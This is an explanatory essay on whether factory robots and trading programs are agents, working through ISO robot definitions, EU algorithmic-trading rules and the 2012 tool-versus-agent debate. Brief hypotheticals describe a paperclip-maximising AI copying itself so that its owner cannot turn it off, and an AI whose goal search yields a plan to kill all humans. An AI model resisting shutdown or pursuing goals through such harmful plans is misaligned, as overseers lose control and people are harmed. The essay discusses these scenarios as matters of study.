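# Are factory robots and trading programs agents? Narrow machines, choice and safety

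## What factory robots and trading programs do, and the terms of the dispute

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves a tool or a workpiece around a factory. A trading program is software that sends orders to a financial market. Both change things in the world without a person approving each step, but many can do very little. A welding arm may repeat one path all day, and a trading program may be able to send only a few kinds of order. Some writers call such a machine an agent because it acts without a person's approval. Others consider it a mere mechanism and reserve the word "agent" for things that choose, plan or have goals of their own.

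The argument has roots in cybernetics and philosophy, but it took its present form in a 2012 exchange about AI. That exchange contrasted agents with tools, meaning software that produces information or a plan for a person to use or discard, and does not carry out the plan itself. Two further questions depend on the argument: whether having few possible actions makes a machine less of an agent, and how capable a machine must be before its being an agent matters for safety.

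### How an industrial robot works

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the current edition of the international standard ISO 8373, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy is the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and ISO suggests judging its degree by the quality of the decision-making and the independence from people. An industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, used for automation in an industrial setting. An arm that a person steers from a distance is a "robotic device" rather than a robot. None of these definitions uses the word "agent".

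The arm is a chain of rigid links connected by joints. Some joints slide, but on a typical welding arm they all rotate like an elbow, and a motor drives each one. Arms commonly have six joints, which give them six degrees of freedom, meaning ways of moving, not choices. The welding gun or gripper at the end is a separate device called the end-effector.

Somebody has to tell the arm where to go, and ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft of the next edition that keeps the definitions of robot and autonomy unchanged, lists several ways of "teaching" it. A technician can lead the arm by hand through the desired positions, or drive it through them with a hand-held control unit. Either way, the controller ends up with an ordered list of poses, each consisting of a position and an orientation. To carry the tool from one pose to the next when the robot runs, the controller works backwards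 from where the tool should be at each instant to a target angle for every joint.

Motors do not land on their targets unaided. Friction, the weight of the arm and the drag of the cables all pull a joint off course, so each joint has a servo loop, a cycle of measuring and correcting. A sensor called an encoder measures the joint's actual angle, the controller compares it with the target, and the motor turns to shrink the difference. A simple textbook version looks like this:

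```
error  = target angle − measured angle
torque = P × error + D × (rate of change of the error)
```

P and D are constants that engineers tune. If the target is 30.0 degrees and the encoder reads 29.8, the error is 0.2 degrees and the motor pushes forward. As the error shrinks, its rate of change is negative, so the D term slows the joint and it settles without overshooting the target. With only these two terms, a loaded arm would sag slightly below its target, because holding up a weight takes torque and an error of zero produces none. Controllers therefore usually add a term that builds up while any error remains, or torque calculated to offset the weight. The controller typically repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times a second.

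This loop corrects only the joints. If a worker clamps a car panel five millimetres out of place, every joint still reaches its target angle with almost no error, but the weld misses the seam by five millimetres. ISO calls an encoder an internal sensor because it measures the robot's own state. To find the misplaced panel, the robot would need an external sensor, such as a camera or a force sensor, and a program that adjusts the motion to its readings.

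### How a trading program works

Like a robot, a trading program takes in data and acts on it, but its actions are messages. The data are current prices, other traders' waiting orders, recent trades, and the program's own holdings. It sends orders, each of which specifies what to trade, whether to buy or sell, how much, at what price and when. It can also change or cancel an order it has already sent.

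A trading program uses a rule or a model to turn data into orders. *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016), a talk by a computer scientist who studies markets, describes a very simple rule. Its "simple arbitrage agent" monitors several markets for differences in the price of the same asset and trades when it finds one. If a share costs 10.00 in one market and a buyer in another offers 10.03, the program buys in the first and sells in the second. Even this trade is risky, because fees may cancel out the three-cent gain and the buyer's offer may be gone before the sell order arrives.

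Other programs work from a mathematical model. A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices. Its danger is getting stuck with a large holding when the price moves. The consultancy slides iason's *Algorithmic Trading* (2026) give as examples two-sided quoting that shifts with the program's inventory, and the Avellaneda–Stoikov model, a standard formula for doing so. The model computes a price around which to quote:

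```
centre = market price − holdings × risk aversion × variance × time left
```

Variance here measures how much the price fluctuates. If the program has bought more than it has sold, its holdings are positive and the centre drops below the market price. Both quotes drop with it, so other traders pay less to buy from the program and receive less for selling to it, and its holdings drift back towards zero. If the program has sold more than it has bought, its holdings are negative and both quotes rise.

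The model can also be a neural network, a program that learns its rule from data. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) noted that such a network's output can be information for a person or another machine, or a tradeable order. He imagined a future trading network called Val and argued that if Val only simulated the market, it would be a "prediction engine". To be a "trading agent", it would also have to take account of its own risk and profit and loss. As he understood it, firms at the time used deep learning to find trading signals, which they then put into older, more predictable kinds of program.

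The rule or model operates within limits. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding guide from the European Union's markets regulator, describes the checks that EU rules require before an order leaves the firm. They include price collars, which stop an order priced outside a set range, and ceilings on an order's value and volume, the number of messages and the number of times a strategy may execute. A "hard block" is a limit that traders cannot override by themselves. Hall also wanted human oversight with a kill switch. Factory robot cells have similar limiting devices, which stop the arm before it leaves its permitted space.

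The EU's MiFID II directive also defines algorithmic trading. ESMA's *Article 4 Definitions* gives the definition as trading where "a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders", with "limited or no human intervention". The parameters include whether to start an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to a trading venue, confirms orders or processes completed trades.

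In ESMA's reading, a firm still falls under this definition if a trader approves every order, because an algorithm has determined part of the order. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity is outside the definition, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade. The law therefore distinguishes between informing a person and settling the content of an order, and it matters little who submits the order. A companion rule, which Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces in its British version, treats human intervention as limited or absent wherever an automated system "makes decisions" at any stage of an order "according to pre-determined parameters". The law evidently counts software following a fixed rule as making a decision. This wording shouldn't be read as a theory of agency, because the rules are meant to control the risks that automated orders pose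 to markets, and a badly set parameter can disrupt a market whether or not the software chose anything.

### Four example machines

Four machines, simplified from common types, are enough to show where views about agency part.

- The replay robot is a welding arm that repeats a path a technician taught it. It has encoders in its joints but no camera, so it goes through the same movements whether or not there is a panel in front of it.
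- The picking robot is an arm with a camera above a bin of mixed parts. For each picture its program scores eight possible grasps, and the arm carries out the one with the highest score.
- The order-slicing program splits a large order into small ones on a fixed schedule, for instance 120,000 shares at 2,000 a minute for an hour. It belongs to the class of "execution algorithms", which in the description of a draft EU technical standard, *RTS 6* (2015), go to work after someone has made the investment decision.
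- The quoting program sets a buying price and a selling price for one share, using a model of the market and its own holdings. It revises both prices as the market or its holdings change, often many times a second.

ESMA gives automated slicing of orders on a time schedule as an example of algorithmic trading, so even the simpler of the two trading programs falls under the directive.

### Actions, policies and objectives

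A few terms help compare a robot arm with software. A system's action set is everything it can do at a given moment. Its policy is the rule that maps what it senses to what it does. Its objective is what its actions are selected to achieve, and a utility function is an objective written as a number to be maximised.

| Machine | Action set at one moment | Policy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay robot | Move to the next stored pose | From the step number to the next pose | A weld along the seam |
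| Picking robot | Eight grasps | From the picture to the highest-scoring grasp | A part out of the bin |
| Order-slicing program | Send the next slice when it is due | From the clock to an order | The whole order filled, spread evenly over the hour |
| Quoting program | Any permitted pair of prices | From market data and holdings to two prices | Profit from the price gap, without a large holding |

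The size of an action set depends on the level of description. The replay robot's controller can send a motor any current within a continuous range, so it has infinitely many possible actions, but the taught program allows exactly one next pose. People who say such a machine has hardly any options are counting at the level of the program.

"Selected" also covers two different processes. The technician did the selecting for the replay robot, perhaps months ago, and nothing in the controller represents a seam or a weld. The picking robot's program selects anew for each picture by comparing scores. Both machines have an objective under the definition above, but part of the dispute is whether it matters that the picking robot makes the comparison itself.

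Capability means how well a system can bring about outcomes, and over how wide a range of situations. A system can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. Wellman lists speed and precision first among the features that distinguish trading algorithms, which respond far faster than humans can. The quoting program may therefore outdo any human trader at its one task, but it cannot do anything else. A system is narrow if it can pursue goals in only one kind of situation, and general if it can do so in many.

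A system can have a narrow goal without being a narrow system. Hall retold a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It improves the factory, raises its own intelligence, drains the world's resources and copies itself so that its owner cannot turn it off. The machine is very general despite its narrow goal, because it can deal with factories, supply and human resistance. The quoting program also has a narrow goal, but it is skilled only within its market.

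### Two senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" is the word most likely to cause confusion here, because people use it for two properties. One is unsupervised action, which means acting without a person approving each step. The other is having self-set goals, which come from the system and not from its designer or user.

When engineers and regulators call a machine autonomous, they nearly always mean that it acts without supervision. ISO's definition refers to "intended tasks", which are tasks that someone other than the robot intends. In the draft edition, a robot in "autonomous mode" accomplishes its assigned mission without direct human intervention, and ISO's example is a service robot waiting for a command. ESMA describes a trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective". Wellman lists autonomy as a special feature of trading algorithms, meaning that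 they apply programmed and learned models to circumstances that perhaps nobody anticipated. This is more demanding than replaying a path without supervision, but the firm still sets the goal.

A machine can act unsupervised and still be under a good deal of human control. An operator can stop the arm, and a trading desk can stop the program from trading, but nobody approves each step in advance. A program that needs a trader's consent for every order is therefore supervised, although ESMA would still class its work as algorithmic trading.

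Unsupervised action and self-set goals can each occur without the other. A person under legal guardianship may have her own plans but be unable to sign for any of them. The replay robot welds through a whole shift without anyone approving its movements, but people set its path, its speed and the purpose of the welding.

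## The view that acting without human approval is enough

The simplest view of agency is that an agent is anything that acts on the world without a person approving each step, wherever its goals come from. The replay robot counts as an agent on this view because it acts unsupervised. Textbooks give the view some support, but its clearest defence is a few paragraphs by a commenter in an online debate about the dangers of future AI.

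### The 2012 exchange

The debate began when Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, which people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to look at. The institute was a small organisation concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he took to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI.

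Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can change the settings, ask for another route or ignore the advice. An agent would also start by calculating which action scores highest on some measure, but it would then carry out that action instead of presenting the result to the user. Where programmers can separate these two steps, they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent, and Karnofsky thought this was true of most or all modern software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with their scores. He believed that an AGI would be far safer as a tool, and that people should expect it to be one by default, because practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did.

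Karnofsky had made this point more broadly a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute's work (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He wrote that pretty much all software makes predictions and suggestions for people, and that they only connect it to something that acts when they are very confident that this is safe. He gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't drive your car.

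In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued that Karnofsky had considered only the examples that suited him. He pointed out that computers reallocate their memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval. Factory robots do the work themselves instead of using bracelets with blinking lights to show a worker how to move, and high-frequency trading programs execute orders within microseconds. People overlook software that doesn't interact with them. Designers leave the human out when human advice costs too much or adds too little, which Yudkowsky thought was the case more often than not.

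Yudkowsky gave no count to support his claim that most lines of code make no suggestions, and his examples don't address Karnofsky's more cautious point that software *can* usually run as a tool. But they do make it hard to believe that nearly all software works by advising people. In that passage, he used the robots and trading programs only as examples of software that doesn't wait for a human. He didn't call them agents, but a commenter went further.

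### The commenter's argument

Another participant had doubted that Yudkowsky's examples were agents. Most of them seemed to be neither agents nor tools under Karnofsky's wording. The participant preferred to define an agent as something that chooses based on what its model predicts, and under that definition the examples looked more like tools. The commenter replied that factory robots and high-frequency traders are "definitely agents rather than tools".

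The commenter argued that welding robots and high-frequency trading programs are agents because they act directly on the world without a human approving their decisions. A welding robot moves three millimetres to the left because its code specifies that movement at that phase of the weld, without first requesting approval or recommending the move. A high-frequency trading program also acts without approval, and the commenter added that it even has a utility function, which is profit.

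The commenter's only reason to hesitate was that the machines are so stupid. The robot has "hardly any degrees of freedom", which must mean options rather than joints. The trading program can choose only among financial securities, and becoming an entrepreneur is not one of its options. But stupidity is only a reason to doubt that the machines are "AI", and they could still be agents without being intelligent.

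This separation of agency from intelligence is the best part of the argument, and Karnofsky's own account supports it. He classed Rybka, a chess program that played better than any human, as a tool. A welding arm acts on its own all day with nothing to work out. If a system can be intelligent without acting unsupervised, and can act unsupervised without being intelligent, anyone who denies that the arm is an agent needs a better reason than its lack of intelligence.

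The step from "not a tool" to "agent" is weaker, because it works only if everything must be one or the other. An agent in Karnofsky's sense calculates the best action and then carries it out. The picking robot does this when it scores eight grasps and executes the best one, and the quoting program does it when it calculates its prices and posts them. The replay robot and the order-slicing program don't calculate a best action, so they aren't agents in his sense. They also present nothing for a user to consider, so they aren't tools. The doubting participant was right about these two machines. All four machines count as agents only if we drop the calculation from Karnofsky's definition, which the commenter did without saying so.

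### What counts as approval

The commenter also treats approval as more definite than it is, since a person can approve actions in advance. A technician taught the replay robot every pose on its path, and so approved each movement, perhaps months earlier. Whoever set up the order-slicing program likewise fixed the size and minute of all sixty orders. Nobody could have approved the picking robot's grasps this way, because nobody had seen the pictures. If advance approval counts, the replay robot and the order-slicing program are not agents even on the commenter's view.

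A defender can answer that the technician approved the movements but not the circumstances. If someone leaves a clamp in the robot's path, or the market collapses halfway through the hour, the machine carries on, though no person has judged the action a good idea in that situation. This answer seems fair, but it slightly changes the definition from acting without approval to acting without anyone checking whether the action suits the situation at the time.

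Even a person who approves an action at the time may have no real control over it. Yudkowsky imagined asking Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why it recommended a pawn move and getting a search tree of billions of possible continuations as the answer. Similarly, an AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer when no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. A person who approves advice she can't assess is formally in charge, but the result is the same as if she weren't there. If a trader clicks through hundreds of orders an hour without reading them, the trading program is a tool in name only. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't made much progress in saying precisely what a human gains by approving a suggestion, and a definition of agency that rests on approval has the same problem.

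If a firm adds a consent button to the quoting program, so that a trader must confirm each pair of prices, the program stops being an agent on this view, although its pricing code hasn't changed. In emails that he and Karnofsky published, Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to turn a tool AGI into something that acts by adding a main loop, a short program that keeps asking for the best action and executing it. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". Tallinn saw this as a reason to worry about tools. It is a tolerable result for a definition of "agent", since a person also becomes a driver by changing seats. But it means that "agent" describes only where a program's output goes, not how the program arrives at it.

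### Whether a trading program maximises profit

The commenter's argument doesn't depend on the remark about profit, but the remark would strengthen it if true. Karnofsky described an agent as "taking actions in order to maximize a utility parameter", and a program that maximised profit would meet that fuller description.

The quoting program comes close if it uses the Avellaneda–Stoikov formula. Avellaneda and Stoikov derived the formula by maximising the expected value of a utility function that depends on the trader's final wealth and penalises risk. If the function counted only profit, the risk aversion in the formula would be zero, and the program would centre its quotes on the market price however many shares it held. Most of the maximising was done in deriving the formula, so a program that uses it only has to put in the current numbers and calculate the result.

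The order-slicing program doesn't maximise profit. It sends 2,000 shares in the seventeenth minute whether the price is 10.00 or 9.00. It has no record of what the client paid and cannot judge whether the trade is wise, because a person made the investment decision. Spreading an order over an hour may well get the client a better price than selling all the shares at once, but that is a person's reason for choosing the schedule.

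One could invent a utility function for the program, such as one point for every slice sent on time, which it would maximise perfectly. But Karnofsky had already noted that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps. If an invented function is enough, the tool has one too, and the contrast disappears. So the commenter's claim, adjusted for risk, holds for some trading programs but not others, and the argument has to rest on the lack of human approval alone.

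### What the textbooks say

A student of AI might find the commenter's conclusion unremarkable. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors. Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents, Multi-Agent Systems, & Cybernetics* (2024), a slide deck from a design consultancy, summarises the five classes of agent in the book's 2003 edition and illustrates them with a self-driving taxi.

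- A simple reflex agent follows rules that link a condition to an action. If the car in front brakes, the taxi brakes.
- A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of how the world changes. An overtaking car, for example, will be closer behind than it was a moment ago.
- A goal-based agent considers what each action would lead to. No rule about brake lights can settle whether to turn left at a junction, because that depends on the passenger's destination.
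- A utility-based agent compares the different ways of reaching the goal, some of which are quicker, safer or cheaper than others.
- A learning agent modifies its own program in the light of its results.

The order-slicing program belongs in the lowest class because it has a single rule, which sends 2,000 shares whenever a minute has passed. The replay robot is only slightly more advanced, since its controller keeps track of which step it has reached. Both are still agents, because even the lowest class counts. Only more sophisticated agents look ahead and pursue explicit goals. The commenter drew much the same distinction between being an agent and being intelligent.

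In *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth define an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, and they count a thermostat as one. It senses the temperature and turns a heater on or off. They write that a preference for a pleasant room is embedded in the thermostat, though it arguably doesn't know this, and that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer. By the same reasoning, the replay robot has a preference, embedded by the technician, for a weld along the seam.

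However, Poole and Mackworth don't share the commenter's reason. They call an agent *autonomous* if it acts without human intervention. A system with a human in the loop is "semi-autonomous", but still an agent. Their examples include a diagnostic system that only gives advice, while people supply its observations and carry out its actions. Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, would presumably qualify as well. The welding robot is therefore an agent by their definition, as the commenter says, but it would still be one if a person had to approve its actions.

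Usage in the technology industry has since become stricter. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, the economist Bryan (2025) describes an agent as AI that autonomously uses tools to plan and perform tasks over an extended period. "Tools" here means things the AI uses in its work, not what Karnofsky meant by the word. Bryan borrows the example of an AI told to set up a web store with $100,000 and earn $1,000,000. None of the four machines plans, so none is an agent by this standard. The commenter did not count it against the trading program that it never considered whether to become an entrepreneur, but by 2025 running a business was a typical example of what an agent might do.

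### The objection that almost any program qualifies

If acting without human approval is enough to make something an agent, many simple programs and devices are agents. One contributor to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion page from the same debate, readily called a script an agent if it checks the status of servers and sends an email under certain conditions. Taken literally, the definition also covers a mousetrap, the software that reallocates a computer's memory, and a payroll program that reads the hours worked and transfers the wages.

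The textbook definition has the same problem. Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that every program is an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Russell and Norvig themselves allowed that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays 4 when given 2 + 2, but they thought this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

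One can accept a definition that covers mousetraps and payroll programs. It is useful to know whether anyone checks a payroll program's transfers before the money leaves the account, even if the same question arises for thousands of other programs. But the people arguing in 2012 wanted the word "agent" to pick out the kind of AI that might be dangerous, and a category that includes mousetraps can't do that on its own. Anyone who keeps the wide definition has to find the source of danger elsewhere, perhaps in a system's capability. The alternative is to narrow the definition, and two older proposals do so without requiring much intelligence.

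### Two narrower tests

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, is one of the founding papers of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It is about purpose rather than agency, and it defines behaviour as purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, such as a torpedo's reaching a ship. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its movements aren't directed at any final condition. Some purposeful behaviour uses negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the movement while it is under way. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship uses such feedback, but a frog that shoots out its tongue at a fly doesn't, because nothing it sees can alter the strike once it has started. One can turn the paper's account into a test of agency by requiring feedback about the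 goal.

To separate agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output normally has no effect on its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone restarts it. A thermostat qualifies because the heater changes the temperature that the thermostat will measure next. Since the owner chooses the temperature, "its own agenda" can't mean that an agent must set its own goals. Franklin and Graesser expected their definition to fail in borderline cases.

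The two tests divide the four machines, although none of them waits for approval:

| Machine | Feedback about the goal (1943) | Affects what it later senses (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting program | Yes | Yes |
| Picking robot | Between grasps, but not during one | Yes |
| Order-slicing program | No | No |
| Replay robot | For joint angles, but not for the weld | Only if the arm counts as part of the environment |

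The quoting program passes both tests easily. Its formula works much like the servo loop in a robot's joint, with the holdings as the error and zero as the target. Suppose the market price is 10.00, and risk aversion, variance and time left multiply to 0.00001 per share. If the program has 1,000 shares too many, it centres its quotes on 9.99, and if it has 1,000 too few, it centres them on 10.01. The joint's controller corrects its error by driving a motor, whereas the quoting program needs other traders to trade at its prices. Those trades change its holdings, which changes its next calculation.

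A single grasp by the picking robot resembles the frog's strike. The camera takes its picture before the arm moves, and no later picture corrects the arm as it reaches for the part. A series of grasps involves looser feedback, because a part that slips from the gripper appears in the next picture and the robot can try again. The robot passes Franklin and Graesser's test because every part it removes or drops changes what the camera will see.

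The order-slicing program fails both tests. Its only input is the clock, which its orders can't affect. If the order in the seventeenth minute finds no buyers, the program still sends 2,000 shares in the eighteenth. A version that added the unsold shares to the next order would pass both tests, because it would have feedback about its goal and its orders would affect its later input. This is a small change to separate an agent from a mere program, though a defender of either test would say it is the right one.

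The replay robot is the hardest case. Each joint has feedback about its angle, but the arm has none about the seam. The robot therefore passes the 1943 test if its goal is to reach the taught poses and fails if its goal is a good weld. Dubberly Design Office's slides describe a second loop around a thermostat, in which a user who finds 68°F too cold resets it to 70°F. A factory can add a similar loop around a welding robot, in which an inspector notices that the welds are five millimetres off and a technician teaches the arm a new path. This loop provides feedback about the seam, but a person detects the error.

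Franklin and Graesser's test also gives a divided answer, which depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is only the controller, the arm is part of its environment, so the encoders sense that environment and every push of a motor changes the next reading. If the system is the whole robot, the encoders measure only the robot, and it senses nothing outside. The definition gives no rule for choosing between these boundaries. The problem hardly arises with a thermostat, because the room is outside the device wherever one draws the boundary. The commenter's robot is a replay robot, which moves three millimetres to the left because its code specifies that movement at that phase of the weld. The narrower tests therefore leave its agency in doubt, although the commenter thought it the most obvious agent.

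## The view that an agent must choose by predicted consequences

The participant in the 2012 thread who doubted that Yudkowsky's examples were agents instead defined an agent as something that models the world and selects its actions by what the model predicts each would cause. A tool may also have a model, and may even use it to select actions, but the selection doesn't depend on predicting each action's consequences. Under this definition, even a machine that acts on its own all day can be a tool.

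A machine can have a model of the world without predicting the results of its own actions. A barrier at a level crossing might calculate when the next train will arrive and come down thirty seconds earlier. It has a small model of the world, but it never compares what would happen if it came down with what would happen if it stayed up. The picking robot does compare the results of its possible actions if each of its eight scores estimates the chance that a grasp will lift a part out of the bin.

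The participant thought that by this standard Yudkowsky's examples all looked more like tools, but was less sure about high-frequency trading, which they didn't know well. Self-driving cars also seemed like tools, because the passenger would accept a route and the car would then follow narrow rules, such as stopping for a red light at a certain distance. But a more advanced car might have to choose an emergency manoeuvre in a situation that nobody could have described in advance, and the participant suspected that fast trading might involve similar choices. The participant later conceded to the commenter that robots and trading programs were agents in Karnofsky's sense, but asked why they should be agents by this standard.

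### Why the definition might matter

The participant usually saw little point in arguing about definitions, but this one seemed worth defending because it picked out things that are especially likely to become dangerous if made more powerful.

The replay robot would still follow the path that the technician taught it if engineers gave it a faster processor. But a program that searches for the action with the best predicted outcome can arrive at actions its designers never thought of when it has more actions to consider and predicts better. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post about Karnofsky's distinction, gives the example of an AI asked to "prevent human suffering". The AI comes up with two plans, one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal, and one to kill all humans. No programmer wrote the second plan, which follows from a carelessly worded goal and a search wide enough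 to include it.

This is a reason to care about how a system chooses, but it doesn't cover every danger. A replay robot with stronger motors is more dangerous to anyone standing in its way, even though it still predicts nothing. The participant presumably meant the danger of unforeseen behaviour. The definition also counts some harmless systems as agents. The picking robot, for example, compares consequences but can do little harm beyond dropping a part. That seems acceptable, because the participant claimed only that such systems would become dangerous with more power.

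*Agent*, a web page on which a research group explains its use of the term, gives a similar definition for much the same reason. An agent has five parts: a boundary with its environment, channels for input and output, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism such as planning that uses the model and the values to choose actions. The group focuses on these properties because it believes they are a major source of danger from AI. It also argues that a system must have a model if it strongly shapes the world to its ends and would do so in many different environments. Actions that help in one environment do harm in another, so the system has to find out which one it is in. A replay robot needs to succeed in only one environment, with every panel in the same place, so this argument gives no reason to expect it to have a model.

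Some physicists and philosophers also define agents this way. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require an agent to model the world, use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. They give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus. If getting wet is worth −10, exercise is worth 5 and the chance of rain is 0.8, walking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and she should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. They contrast such an agent with simple reflex agents such as the thermostat. They think their definition captures what people do when they deliberate, but they don't claim it is the only proper concept of agency.

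Adlam and her co-authors also consider whether a system could look up the right action in a stored table instead of using a model. They reply that in any complex setting the table would need too many entries. This is convincing for a person choosing how to travel, but much less so for a machine with a narrow task. A table with a few thousand entries could tell a quoting program what prices to set for each level of holdings and each minute of the day. If someone had used a good model to fill in the table, the program would behave exactly like one that deliberated. So watching a narrow machine do well isn't enough to tell whether it chooses by consequences.

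### A planner that only reports

Choosing by consequences and acting without approval are separate properties, and Karnofsky himself had described a program with one and not the other. It appears in the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published with the transcript of a phone conversation. His first sketch, on 13 May 2011, had two lines. A person supplied a hypothetical action, and the program predicted the result and printed it. That program chose nothing. Five days later he sent Tallinn a longer version, which he called the "Google Maps AGI". In simplified form it works like this:

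```
goal = a scoring function built from what the user asks for
best = nothing yet
for each possible action:
    outcome = prediction of what the action would lead to
    score   = how well the outcome meets the goal
    if score is higher than the best so far, keep this action
report the best action
```

The longer program compares the predicted outcomes of every action on its list, as the participant's definition requires of an agent, but then it only reports the result. It breaks the recommended action into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions so that the user can examine them. Karnofsky stipulated that the data and the list of actions were fixed, so the program could not gather more data. Only the prediction step needed to surpass what people and computers could already do. He asked Tallinn which step worried him, and Tallinn chose the prediction step.

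*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a 2012 passage in which Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps has no "utility" it seeks to maximise. But the planner he described in 2011 has a scoring function and searches for the action with the highest score. The two statements are compatible if "seeks" means acting on the world to raise the score, because the planner only finds the action and leaves it to the user to act.

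Whether the planner is an agent under the participant's definition depends on whose action it makes predictions about. A route planner predicts how long the drive will take if the user follows a given route. Its own action is to display a map, and it doesn't predict how the display will affect the user. In the 2012 discussion over AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises its reward, someone suggested that AIXI would be a tool if its only output were a monitor. The reply, along the lines of the participant's definition, was that AIXI would still be an agent because it would choose what to show according to how well that served its goals. A variant that found the best action and simply displayed it would be a tool. A route planner that predicted drivers' reactions as well as traffic might leave a steep hill off the map if drivers tended to reject the fastest route on seeing it.

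The table below leaves out this complication. A system counts as choosing by consequences if it selects either its actions or its recommendations by predicting their consequences.

| | Chooses by predicted consequences | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts unapproved** | Picking robot, if its scores estimate success | Replay robot |
| **Leaves the action to a person** | Karnofsky's planner | Alarm that sounds when a share falls below a set price |

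The commenter's definition covers the whole top row, while Karnofsky's agents are only in the top left. The participant's definition excludes the replay robot, and also the planner unless it chooses its words for their effect.

Tallinn's main loop would move the planner up the left-hand column. In his example, the loop repeatedly requested the best data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Only the last line of the search would change, from reporting the action to executing it. A similar change to the price alarm would produce a program that sells when the share falls below the set price. If the danger lies in the search, the participant was right to define agency by it. Karnofsky's distinction still helps us ask whether a person has a chance to notice that the plan involves the oxygen.

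### An experiment to detect agents

Applying the participant's definition requires looking inside the machine to see whether it makes predictions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a definition that one can test from outside. A system is an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit meets this definition because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't, since it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

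Kenton and his colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, express the idea with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The method has four steps.

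1. Draw the ordinary variables. The mouse's choice of direction affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese.
2. Give each of these variables a *mechanism variable*, which stands for the rule that determines it. For the position, this is the chance of slipping. For getting the cheese, it is the chance that the cheese is on the right. For the choice of direction, it is the mouse's policy.
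3. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and see whether the policy changes. If it does, draw an arrow from that mechanism to the policy.
4. Cut some of the links between the ordinary variables and repeat the experiment, to find out what the mouse is after.

With the original numbers, the mouse does better by heading right:

```
heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of cheese
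heading left:  0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 chance of cheese
```

If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will head left. The mouse will also head left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The graph therefore has arrows from both the cheese mechanism and the ice mechanism to the policy.

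The fourth step separates the mouse's goal from the means to it. If the experimenter gives the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse's position independent of the direction it chooses. If the policy then stops responding to where the cheese is, it must have responded earlier because of what the choice could achieve. The method uses these results to label the direction a decision and the cheese a utility.

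The mouse has to be able to learn about each change, so Kenton and his colleagues imagine putting it in the squares repeatedly. A change to a mechanism applies in every round, and the experimenter records the policy once the mouse has finished learning. Shoving the mouse to the left in a single round is different, because it changes an ordinary variable and gives the mouse nothing to adapt to.

They prove that the method labels everything correctly under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. No factory could meet these conditions. They also offer the method as a guide for thought experiments, which is the more realistic way to apply it to a welding robot.

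### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

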